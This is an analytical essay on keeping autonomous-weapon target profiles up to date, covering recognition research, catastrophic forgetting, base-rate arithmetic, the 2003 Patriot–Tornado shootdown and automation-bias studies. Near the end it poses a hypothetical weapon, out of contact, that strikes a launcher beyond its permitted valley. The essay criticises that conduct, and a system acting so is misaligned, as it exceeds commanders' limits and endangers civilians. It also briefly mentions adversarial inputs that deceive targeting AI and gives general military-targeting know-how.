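Collecting images of the real objects can greatly improve recognition, and sometimes a few are enough. Radar images of foreign military vehicles are expensive to obtain, so engineers often simulate them from three-dimensional models. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks on simulated images and tested them on real ones in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, a study by a university and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A network trained only on simulations identified its ten target types correctly 43 per cent of the time. Adding 250 real images, roughly 20 for each type in training, doubled this to 86 per cent.

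The improvement was smaller once the test also included vehicles that the network was supposed to reject. Flynn and colleagues had trained the network to reject some of these vehicles and kept others out of the training data. Accuracy across the targets and all these other vehicles rose from 41 per cent to 71 per cent. Combining 25 networks raised accuracy on the targets to 92 per cent, but overall accuracy only to about 75 per cent. In many of the remaining errors, the system mistook a vehicle it should have rejected for one of two target types. New images of the targets corrected most of the errors about targets but helped much less with vehicles that were missing from the training data.

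New images can also help a network adjust to a different region. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by two American universities and a US Army laboratory, examined software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. Such software becomes less accurate in a new region because the roads, buildings, light and vehicles differ. The researchers had people mark only whether each photograph of the new region contained a vehicle, which is much quicker than drawing a box around every vehicle. A generative model then produced labelled images in the style of the new region, and training on these raised the detection score by 4 to 23 per cent, depending on the regions and the software.

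This is encouraging for anyone who has to update a weapon quickly, since a few people could probably label thousands of photographs in a day. But they would first need photographs of the region, and the software only had to find vehicles, not distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

Average scores can hide which objects a system still fails to recognise after an update. In the ship study, one network trained on images from one satellite scored 64 per cent on images from another because it labelled almost everything a cargo ship, and cargo ships made up about 64 per cent of the test. It recognised none of the tankers and almost none of the fishing vessels. Awais and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for each class. For a weapon, accuracy on fishing vessels could matter more than the average, even though they are not intended targets.

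An enemy can also change appearances on purpose. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns of inputs designed to make a system classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective. Unlike bad weather, an enemy can look for the conditions in which recognition is weakest, so a test on typical images is a poor guide to how well a weapon will withstand deception. Analysts can add examples of a deception once they discover it, but by then the weapon may already have made the mistake.

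### What retraining can damage

A neural network uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to recognise all classes of object, so teaching it a new object can change how it classifies old ones. If the training data no longer includes examples of the old objects, training does not penalise changes that make the network worse at recognising them. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting.

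Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, a study with British defence funding, measured the effect on radar signals. They taught a network 54 kinds of signal in ten batches and then tested it on all of them. They scored it with a figure called F1, which is high only if the network finds most examples of each class and is usually right when it names that class. With five passes through the data for each batch, the results were:

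| How the researchers added each new batch | Score on all 54 signals |
|---|---|
| Training on the new signals only | 0.9% |
| Best method that kept a small store of old examples | 48.2% |
| Retraining on all old and new signals together | 72.5% |

Training on new signals alone erased nearly everything the network had learned. Adding a small store of 5,120 examples, fewer than a hundred for each signal, recovered about two-thirds of what full retraining achieved. The best method did as well as full retraining if the researchers specified which batch a signal came from, but a weapon in flight would not normally have that information.

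Forgetting is therefore mainly a risk when an army updates in haste. An army that keeps its old training data and has time to retrain on the old and new data together can avoid most of the problem. Armies will be most tempted to train on the new data alone when a new radar has just shot down an aircraft and commanders want the correction by morning, or when a unit in the field has the new recordings but not the archive.

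Rabie and colleagues also tested their system under favorable conditions. All the signals were synthetic, though the researchers had sent some over the air. Every new example had the correct label, and new signals were already marked as new. In practice, analysts have to label the examples and spot the new signals, so the scores show what retraining can do if the analysts make no mistakes.

When there are very few images of a new object, accuracy depends heavily on the method used to learn it. In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2025) started with four vehicles from MSTAR, an older set of radar images of ten vehicles, most of them military. They then added the other six one at a time, with only five images of each. The accuracy of the best earlier method fell from 99.7 per cent to 64.8 per cent, while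 their own method started lower, at 94.5 per cent, and fell to 83.6 per cent. Forgetting explains only part of these falls, because choosing among ten vehicles is harder than choosing among four, and five images are very little to learn from.

When there are plenty of images, forgetting can almost disappear. *IncSAR* (2024) reports a method that added the same six vehicles, with more than 200 images of each, without storing any of the old images. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 99.2 per cent.

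This is good evidence against the idea that a network must forget when it learns. But the training and test images in MSTAR come from almost the same angle, and the background contains strong clues to the vehicle's identity. Shaya found that a network could identify the vehicle 73 per cent of the time from a thin frame of ground around the edge of the image. These studies therefore show that a network can keep old knowledge when its surroundings stay the same, but not that it can learn a new vehicle and adapt to a new landscape at once, which an army that has just moved to a different front would need.

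Another approach is to keep examples outside the network. *SAR-RAG* (2026) proposes a system that looks up similar radar images in a database before it answers, and a person could check new material as part of the process. People could then correct or remove one example without retraining the whole network. However, the database would still have gaps that someone would have to notice.

Forgetting is more dangerous for some classes than for others. If a network forgets an old type of tank, the weapon may pass over a lawful target. Networks also learn to recognize civilian vehicles so that they can tell them apart from targets. If a network forgets what a school bus looks like, it may assign the bus to a class it still recognizes, possibly a target. The case-by-case comparison that engineers make before releasing an update should therefore include plenty of civilian objects, even when the update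 concerns only a new tank.

### The same profile on a busier road

A weapon can become much less reliable even if every object looks exactly as it did in training. Suppose a target profile describes a purpose-built military truck that the enemy's army uses and civilians don't. In tests, the profile matches 95 per cent of these trucks and 2 per cent of civilian trucks. These numbers and the traffic figures that follow are hypothetical.

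On a road near the front there is one civilian truck for every military one. For every 100 of each, the profile matches 95 military trucks and 2 civilian ones, so about 98 per cent of the matches are military:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.02) = 0.979

The front then moves, and the army sends the same weapon to a district with 50 civilian trucks for each military one. Now the calculation is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 50 × 0.02) = 0.487

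About 49 per cent of the matches are military, so slightly more than half of the strikes would hit civilian trucks. As with the launchers and lorries, the probability that a match is military depends on the surrounding traffic.

Neither the profile nor the trucks have changed. An analyst who compared new photographs of both kinds of truck with the old ones would find no difference, and engineers who repeated the original test would get 95 per cent and 2 per cent again. People who updated only the recorded characteristics of objects would therefore conclude that everything was in order.

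Improving the description of the military truck would hardly help either. If the profile matched every military truck, the share of correct matches would rise only from 49 to 50 per cent. To get back to 98 per cent, engineers would have to cut the rate of false matches from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that they had done so, they would need to test about 7,500 different civilian trucks without one false match.

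Raising the match threshold might not be enough, because there may be no setting that removes nearly all the false matches and still leaves the weapon useful.

The missing information is roughly how many civilian trucks use the district's roads, and at what times. Someone needs to find this out and tell the commander before launch. The commander might then choose a smaller area, a road closed to civilians or a different weapon. A traffic estimate can go out of date quickly, for instance on a market day or when a town starts to evacuate.

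People could use the weapon's records to spot a problem if they knew how many matches to expect. With 20 military trucks and 20 civilian ones in the area, the profile should produce about 19 matches. With 20 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it should produce about 39. An analyst with good reason to think only 20 military trucks were there would see from the 39 matches that something was wrong. It would be much better to get that count from a flight without explosives.

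### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery, which fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. This happened partly because a stored description of targets was too broad for the place where the army used it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the official inquiry's findings.

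The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It based this on the aircraft's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself. The Tornado had just begun descending towards the base, and the battery's screen showed it as a missile coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

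The Patriot's crew launched the missile, so the system was not working as an autonomous weapon. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but this means it was largely cut off from its headquarters. The case is still useful because the crew acted on an incorrect match between a track and stored criteria.

According to the inquiry, the criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The criteria may have described the world's missiles quite well, but in Kuwait they also fitted a friendly jet coming in to land. They had not gone out of date, so people who updated them only on news of enemy equipment would have had no reason to change them.

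Like the computer, the operators had been prepared mainly for generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq. Their training had also emphasized trusting the system more than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed. A reply from this equipment would have prevented the attack. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. This was a failure of updating, and the inquiry thought the battery's poor communications might have contributed to it, since its own equipment was still on the way from the United States. The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, the instructions to aircrew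 and the route planning, which had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US government news story, reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. Officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's equipment. The American and British accounts agree on most of the facts but differ in emphasis. The British explanation is more useful to anyone who has to write a target profile, because faults in identification equipment are foreseeable, and criteria that classify a friendly aircraft as a hostile missile when it sends no identification signal leave very little margin for them.

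Tighter criteria would also have carried a risk. If Iraq had secretly acquired an unfamiliar missile before the war, a profile limited to the known threat might have let it reach the soldiers the battery was protecting. Anyone who narrows a profile for local conditions has to be fairly sure what weapons the enemy has and know what else will be flying nearby.

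## Whether people can notice changes and act in time

Updating depends on analysts, who prepare target information over days or weeks, and on operators, who supervise a mission and may have only seconds to act. Both have to notice that something is out of date, know what to change, and have the authority and time to change it or stop the weapon. Before the 2003 war, people had time to narrow the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles in Iraq, but once the Tornado aircraft appeared on the screen as a missile, the crew had about a minute to act.

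### Analysts before the mission

Analysts sometimes notice a change, but no one acts on it. An American analyst did the difficult part by noticing changes at the Minab site in 2019, but the analyst's remark never reached the official database.

Software that directs analysts' attention can also mislead them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of possible matches that a computer has ranked by similarity. The researchers shuffled the lists so that rank no longer indicated similarity, but the examiners still spent more time on whichever print seemed to rank highest. Analysts who received a ranked list of profiles to check would probably do much the same, and a profile near the bottom could stay wrong for years.

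Analysts also have to choose the right correction. Asking engineers to retrain the network is the obvious response to an increase in false matches, but it achieves little if the cause is heavier civilian traffic. Someone who knows the local roads is more likely to recognize that cause than someone who knows only the sensor.

AI tools are reducing the number of people who might notice a problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with twenty people what had taken a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Some of the people in the larger cell presumably knew things that were not in the files.

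### Operators during the mission

An operator supervising an autonomous weapon may have nothing to do for hours and then have to act at once. Devitt argues that people's attention fades when a system does very little for a long time. When it acts faster than they can follow, they feel powerless and may choose not to intervene, even if things are going badly, to avoid blame for the result.

Supervision also becomes harder as the number of weapons grows. Suppose each weapon finds a match about once every ten minutes, at random, and an operator needs one minute to examine it before the weapon strikes. With two weapons, the chance that the other one finds a match during that minute is about 10 per cent. With ten weapons, the chance that at least one of the other nine does so is 59 per cent:

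1 − e^(−9 × 1/10) = 0.59

She would then have to hurry or let one of the strikes go ahead unexamined. A second operator would help, but an army that has to keep adding operators loses much of the reduction in staff it wanted from autonomy.

Tiredness affects both people's answers and how well they judge those answers. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people on detecting undersea threats, with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert, but it seemed to keep detection from getting worse as they tired. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator may therefore be less likely to ask for a second opinion when she has mistaken something harmless for a target.

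### Over-reliance among the general public

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

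They did so 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators rely on a system more, although Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

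Switching is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so many had good reason to think almost any adviser knew more than they did.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, measured errors directly. Seventeen volunteers in virtual reality viewed a landscape from a drone and sorted objects into targets and non-targets within about 2.5 seconds. An AI assistant marked each object red or blue. One version marked them immediately, and the other was slower but more accurate.

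The volunteers were right 87 per cent of the time when the fast assistant was right, but only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when it was wrong. With the slow assistant, the figures were 90 and 61 per cent. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since a delay lets people form their own view first. That is plausible, but the slow assistant was also more reliable, so the experiment does not separate the effect of delay from that of reliability.

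### Over-reliance among trained people

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

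The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The comparable public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for updating, because it suggests that trained users will rely less on a new profile if told it has had little testing.

The study is weaker evidence that military training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also students earning a small course bonus, and they were not under fire. Most importantly for autonomous weapons, the experiment measured whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed a problem when the system gave no warning, which a supervisor has to do.

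Experienced professionals can make the same mistake far more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
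|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the best group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Reading a mammogram is much harder than comparing an aircraft's wing with a guide, which may explain why the radiologists did so much worse than the cadets. Deciding whether a blurred vehicle is a launcher or a combine harvester is probably more like reading a mammogram.

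People can also err by distrusting a system too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The Patriot crew in Kuwait made the opposite mistake of trusting its system too much, so simply teaching operators to be more suspicious would not prevent both kinds of error.

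Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI, because the study counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, which appears to include people who were already right.

Updates that make a weapon more accurate may also make its supervisors less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-rely more on automation that is consistently accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose an update cuts a weapon's wrong matches from 10 in 100 to 2, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 20 per cent of them instead of 70 per cent. The mistakes that get through still fall from 3 in 100 to 1.6, so the update is worthwhile, but the army should no longer count on the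 supervisor to catch the errors that remain.

### Quick reviews in Gaza and Iran

Reporting on recent wars gives some idea of how people review targets under pressure. It provides little evidence about how autonomous weapons behave by themselves, because it mostly concerns decision support systems, which do harm only if a person acts on their output.

The best-known case is Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers approved AI targeting outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They reportedly used that time mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person. The Israeli military said in 2024 that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

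Kahn and colleagues conclude from later reporting that the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were likely incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The public cannot settle the disagreement without the military's records, but it matters which account is right. Officers who hurried their reviews needed more time, but longer reviews might have approved the same targets if commanders' policy was to accept weak evidence.

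*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation at the Geneva talks as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". The delegation concluded that people can sometimes exercise more judgement through automation, by making their choices in advance. This is a fair argument for updating, provided that people have more than twenty seconds to make those choices.

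Reviewers often lack time because there are too few of them. On the first day of the Iran campaign, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which 21 people working eight-hour shifts could do in a day. At twenty seconds each, one person could do it in under six hours. The longer review therefore needs twenty more people, and an army with the money for 1,000 strikes can presumably pay for them.

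Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision support system can become an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator approves whatever it recommends. They also point out that speed allows more attacks before anyone gets better information. An army that updates its weapons faces a similar risk when analysts approve new profiles as quickly as software can draft them.

### Training and better displays

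The cadets' results suggest that training can help, but the radiologists' suggest that it will not be enough. Training should probably include cases where the system is wrong, because operators who have only seen it succeed have no reason to look for failures. It should also include cases like the *Vincennes*, where the crew should believe the system.

A better display could show why the software matched an object and how old the information is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested people who managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice, and found that they used the advice more accurately when the system was more transparent. Showing them the automation's confidence level did not improve accuracy, decision time or workload. This fits what is known about recognition networks, which can give a combine harvester as high a confidence score as a tank.

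A profile's age and source are more like an explanation than like a confidence score. An operator can see what to worry about from "based on one recording from March, near a harbour", but not from "97 per cent". The experiment did not test age or source, so this is an inference from its results. Displays also don't help people who ignore them, as commanders seem to have done when they reportedly set aside alerts about old records in Iran.

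### Expiry dates for target profiles

An expiry date makes a weapon stop using a profile that nobody has renewed, even if nobody has noticed a problem. No public experiment appears to have tested expiry dates for target profiles, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how they would work. The expiry period should start from the date of the newest evidence about the object. If it started from the last review, analysts could keep renewing a profile without learning anything new.

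Renewal also takes work. A library of 600 profiles that each last 90 days needs about seven renewals a day. If a proper check takes four hours, that is nearly 27 hours of work a day, enough for more than three full-time analysts. A unit with one analyst could check two profiles a day and would have to let the other five expire or renew them unchecked. During a war, commanders would push to renew them unchecked.

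The army could reduce the work by renewing some profiles less often, perhaps yearly for a military radar and weekly for a vehicle also sold to civilians. Defensive systems need more care, because a ship's crew could die if the profile for an incoming missile expired during an attack. It would be safer for the system to warn the crew well before the profile expires and let the captain decide.

### Independent checks and the authority to stop

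A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. Two people who each miss 10 per cent of faulty updates will both miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but they may both miss the full 10 per cent if they rely on the same wrong label.

Baker and colleagues found something similar when they combined their volunteers' answers into simulated teams of eight. The teams reached the right answer every time the slow assistant was wrong, but only 74 per cent of the time when the fast assistant was wrong, because the fast one had misled many members in the same way. The members never talked to each other, so real teams might do better or worse. But the result supports having the second reviewer reach a view before seeing what the software or the first reviewer concluded.

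Adding a person can also make a good system worse. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports five experiments in which Carragher and Hancock asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same face. People did better with the algorithm's help than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone, because they overturned its correct decisions and missed its errors. A human reviewer is therefore most useful when she has information the system lacks, such as a report that a bus company has just bought the same model of vehicle.

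That reviewer also needs the power to act on what she knows. An analyst can usually correct a record but cannot stop a launch, and the commander who can stop it may not know that the record is wrong. One solution is to let any analyst responsible for a profile suspend it immediately, and to require a commander who wants to keep using it to say so in writing, so that there is a record of who overruled the analyst. Some suspensions would be unnecessary, and the army would miss lawful targets as a result. That is usually acceptable for a weapon that searches for vehicles, but for a system that defends a ship, the captain should decide whether to suspend the profile. Suspending a profile cannot stop a weapon that is already in flight and out of contact.

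### Meaningful human command

Many proposals for human control assume that a person watches the weapon and can intervene. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that this is unrealistic in war because the enemy attacks communications and events move too fast. They take the term from Devitt but base it on mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose how. A machine would receive the commander's intent, limits on what it may do, and instructions on when to report back.

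In one fictional example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report if it becomes too exposed or if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests permission, but its message does not get through, so it takes the detour because the commander's main aim is to save the soldier. The commander approves this afterwards.

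Hepworth and colleagues treat the ambulance's detour as an example of disciplined initiative, which it is, but the same kind of initiative would be alarming in a weapon. If a commander permits attacks on launchers inside one valley, a weapon that is out of contact could find a launcher just beyond it and reason that the commander would want it destroyed. But the commander may have drawn the line there because of a village. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons took a safer approach. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, it required a weapon that could not complete an engagement in line with its operator's intentions to seek further input or end the engagement.

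The proposal's reporting instructions are more useful. A commander could set a weapon to report, or to stop, if it finds twice as many matches as expected or detects vehicles that fit the profile poorly. This would help people notice that a profile no longer suits the area without watching the whole mission. This approach still depends on someone knowing how many matches to expect.

Nobody has tested the proposal in a trial, and evidence from medicine suggests it could fail. Devitt modelled her advance control directives on the instructions that patients leave for their doctors, and she concedes that ample evidence shows such instructions often fail to bring about the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and the conversations beforehand rarely cover what happens later. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. That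 is a good argument for keeping a weapon's task narrow and against giving the weapon a broad intent to interpret.

### Who is responsible when an update is late or wrong

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whoever made the mistake. It is harder to say which person is responsible.

Suppose an analyst reports on Monday that the enemy has sold a type of vehicle to farmers. Engineers remove the vehicle from the weapon's target profile on Wednesday, and testers plan to release the new version on Friday. On Thursday a commander launches a weapon that still has the old profile, and it destroys a farmer's vehicle. If the commander knew about the report, she is mainly responsible, because she could have waited or chosen another weapon. If nobody told her, more of the responsibility lies with whoever should have passed the report on. The testers may have done nothing wrong, since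 an untested update could have been more dangerous than a late one.

Under Margulies's standard, the commander would also be at fault if she had never arranged to receive such reports, so she could not escape responsibility by staying ignorant. But Devitt points out that people are responsible for a decision only if they had the information and the ability to make it properly. A commander whose staff gave her partial information to suit their own purposes would not meet that condition.

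A wrong update is harder still to trace to one person. Suppose five people in turn collect, label, engineer, test and approve it, and each has a 2 per cent chance of introducing or missing a serious fault. About one update in ten will then go wrong at some stage:

1 − 0.98^5 = 0.096

If several people work on each update, each may make an error one time in fifty without being negligent, yet an army that releases an update every few days would field a faulty one every few weeks. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem", in which a weapon's behaviour reflects the decisions of many people at different stages of its life. Criminal law is poorly suited to this problem because it generally requires proof of what a particular person knew or intended. The duty to verify targets may not help either, since it probably does not bind an analyst who mislabelled a recording two years before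 an attack.

Blame then tends to fall on whoever acted last. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how decision support affects people's sense of moral responsibility, gave participants seven seconds to choose an action for a drone in trouble or reject all the options. In the final trial, every action on offer led to a crash. An operator who learns of an error moments before impact may have equally little real choice, even though the people who built the target profile and chose the search area had many options.

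Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability with the military unit as a whole. This reflects how the work is done, and it may be the best way to find out what went wrong, because people are more candid when they are not defending themselves. But if only the unit is accountable, individuals have less reason to speak up about a doubtful profile.

An army can make individual responsibility clearer by assigning it before anything goes wrong. It could name one officer for each target profile, who must act on new reports within a fixed time. The commander who launches the weapon would sign for the version of the profile it carries and confirm that she has read the outstanding reports about it. If those reports mentioned the vehicle sold to farmers on Thursday, she could not claim that nobody had told her. If they did not, investigators would know which officer to ask about the omission.
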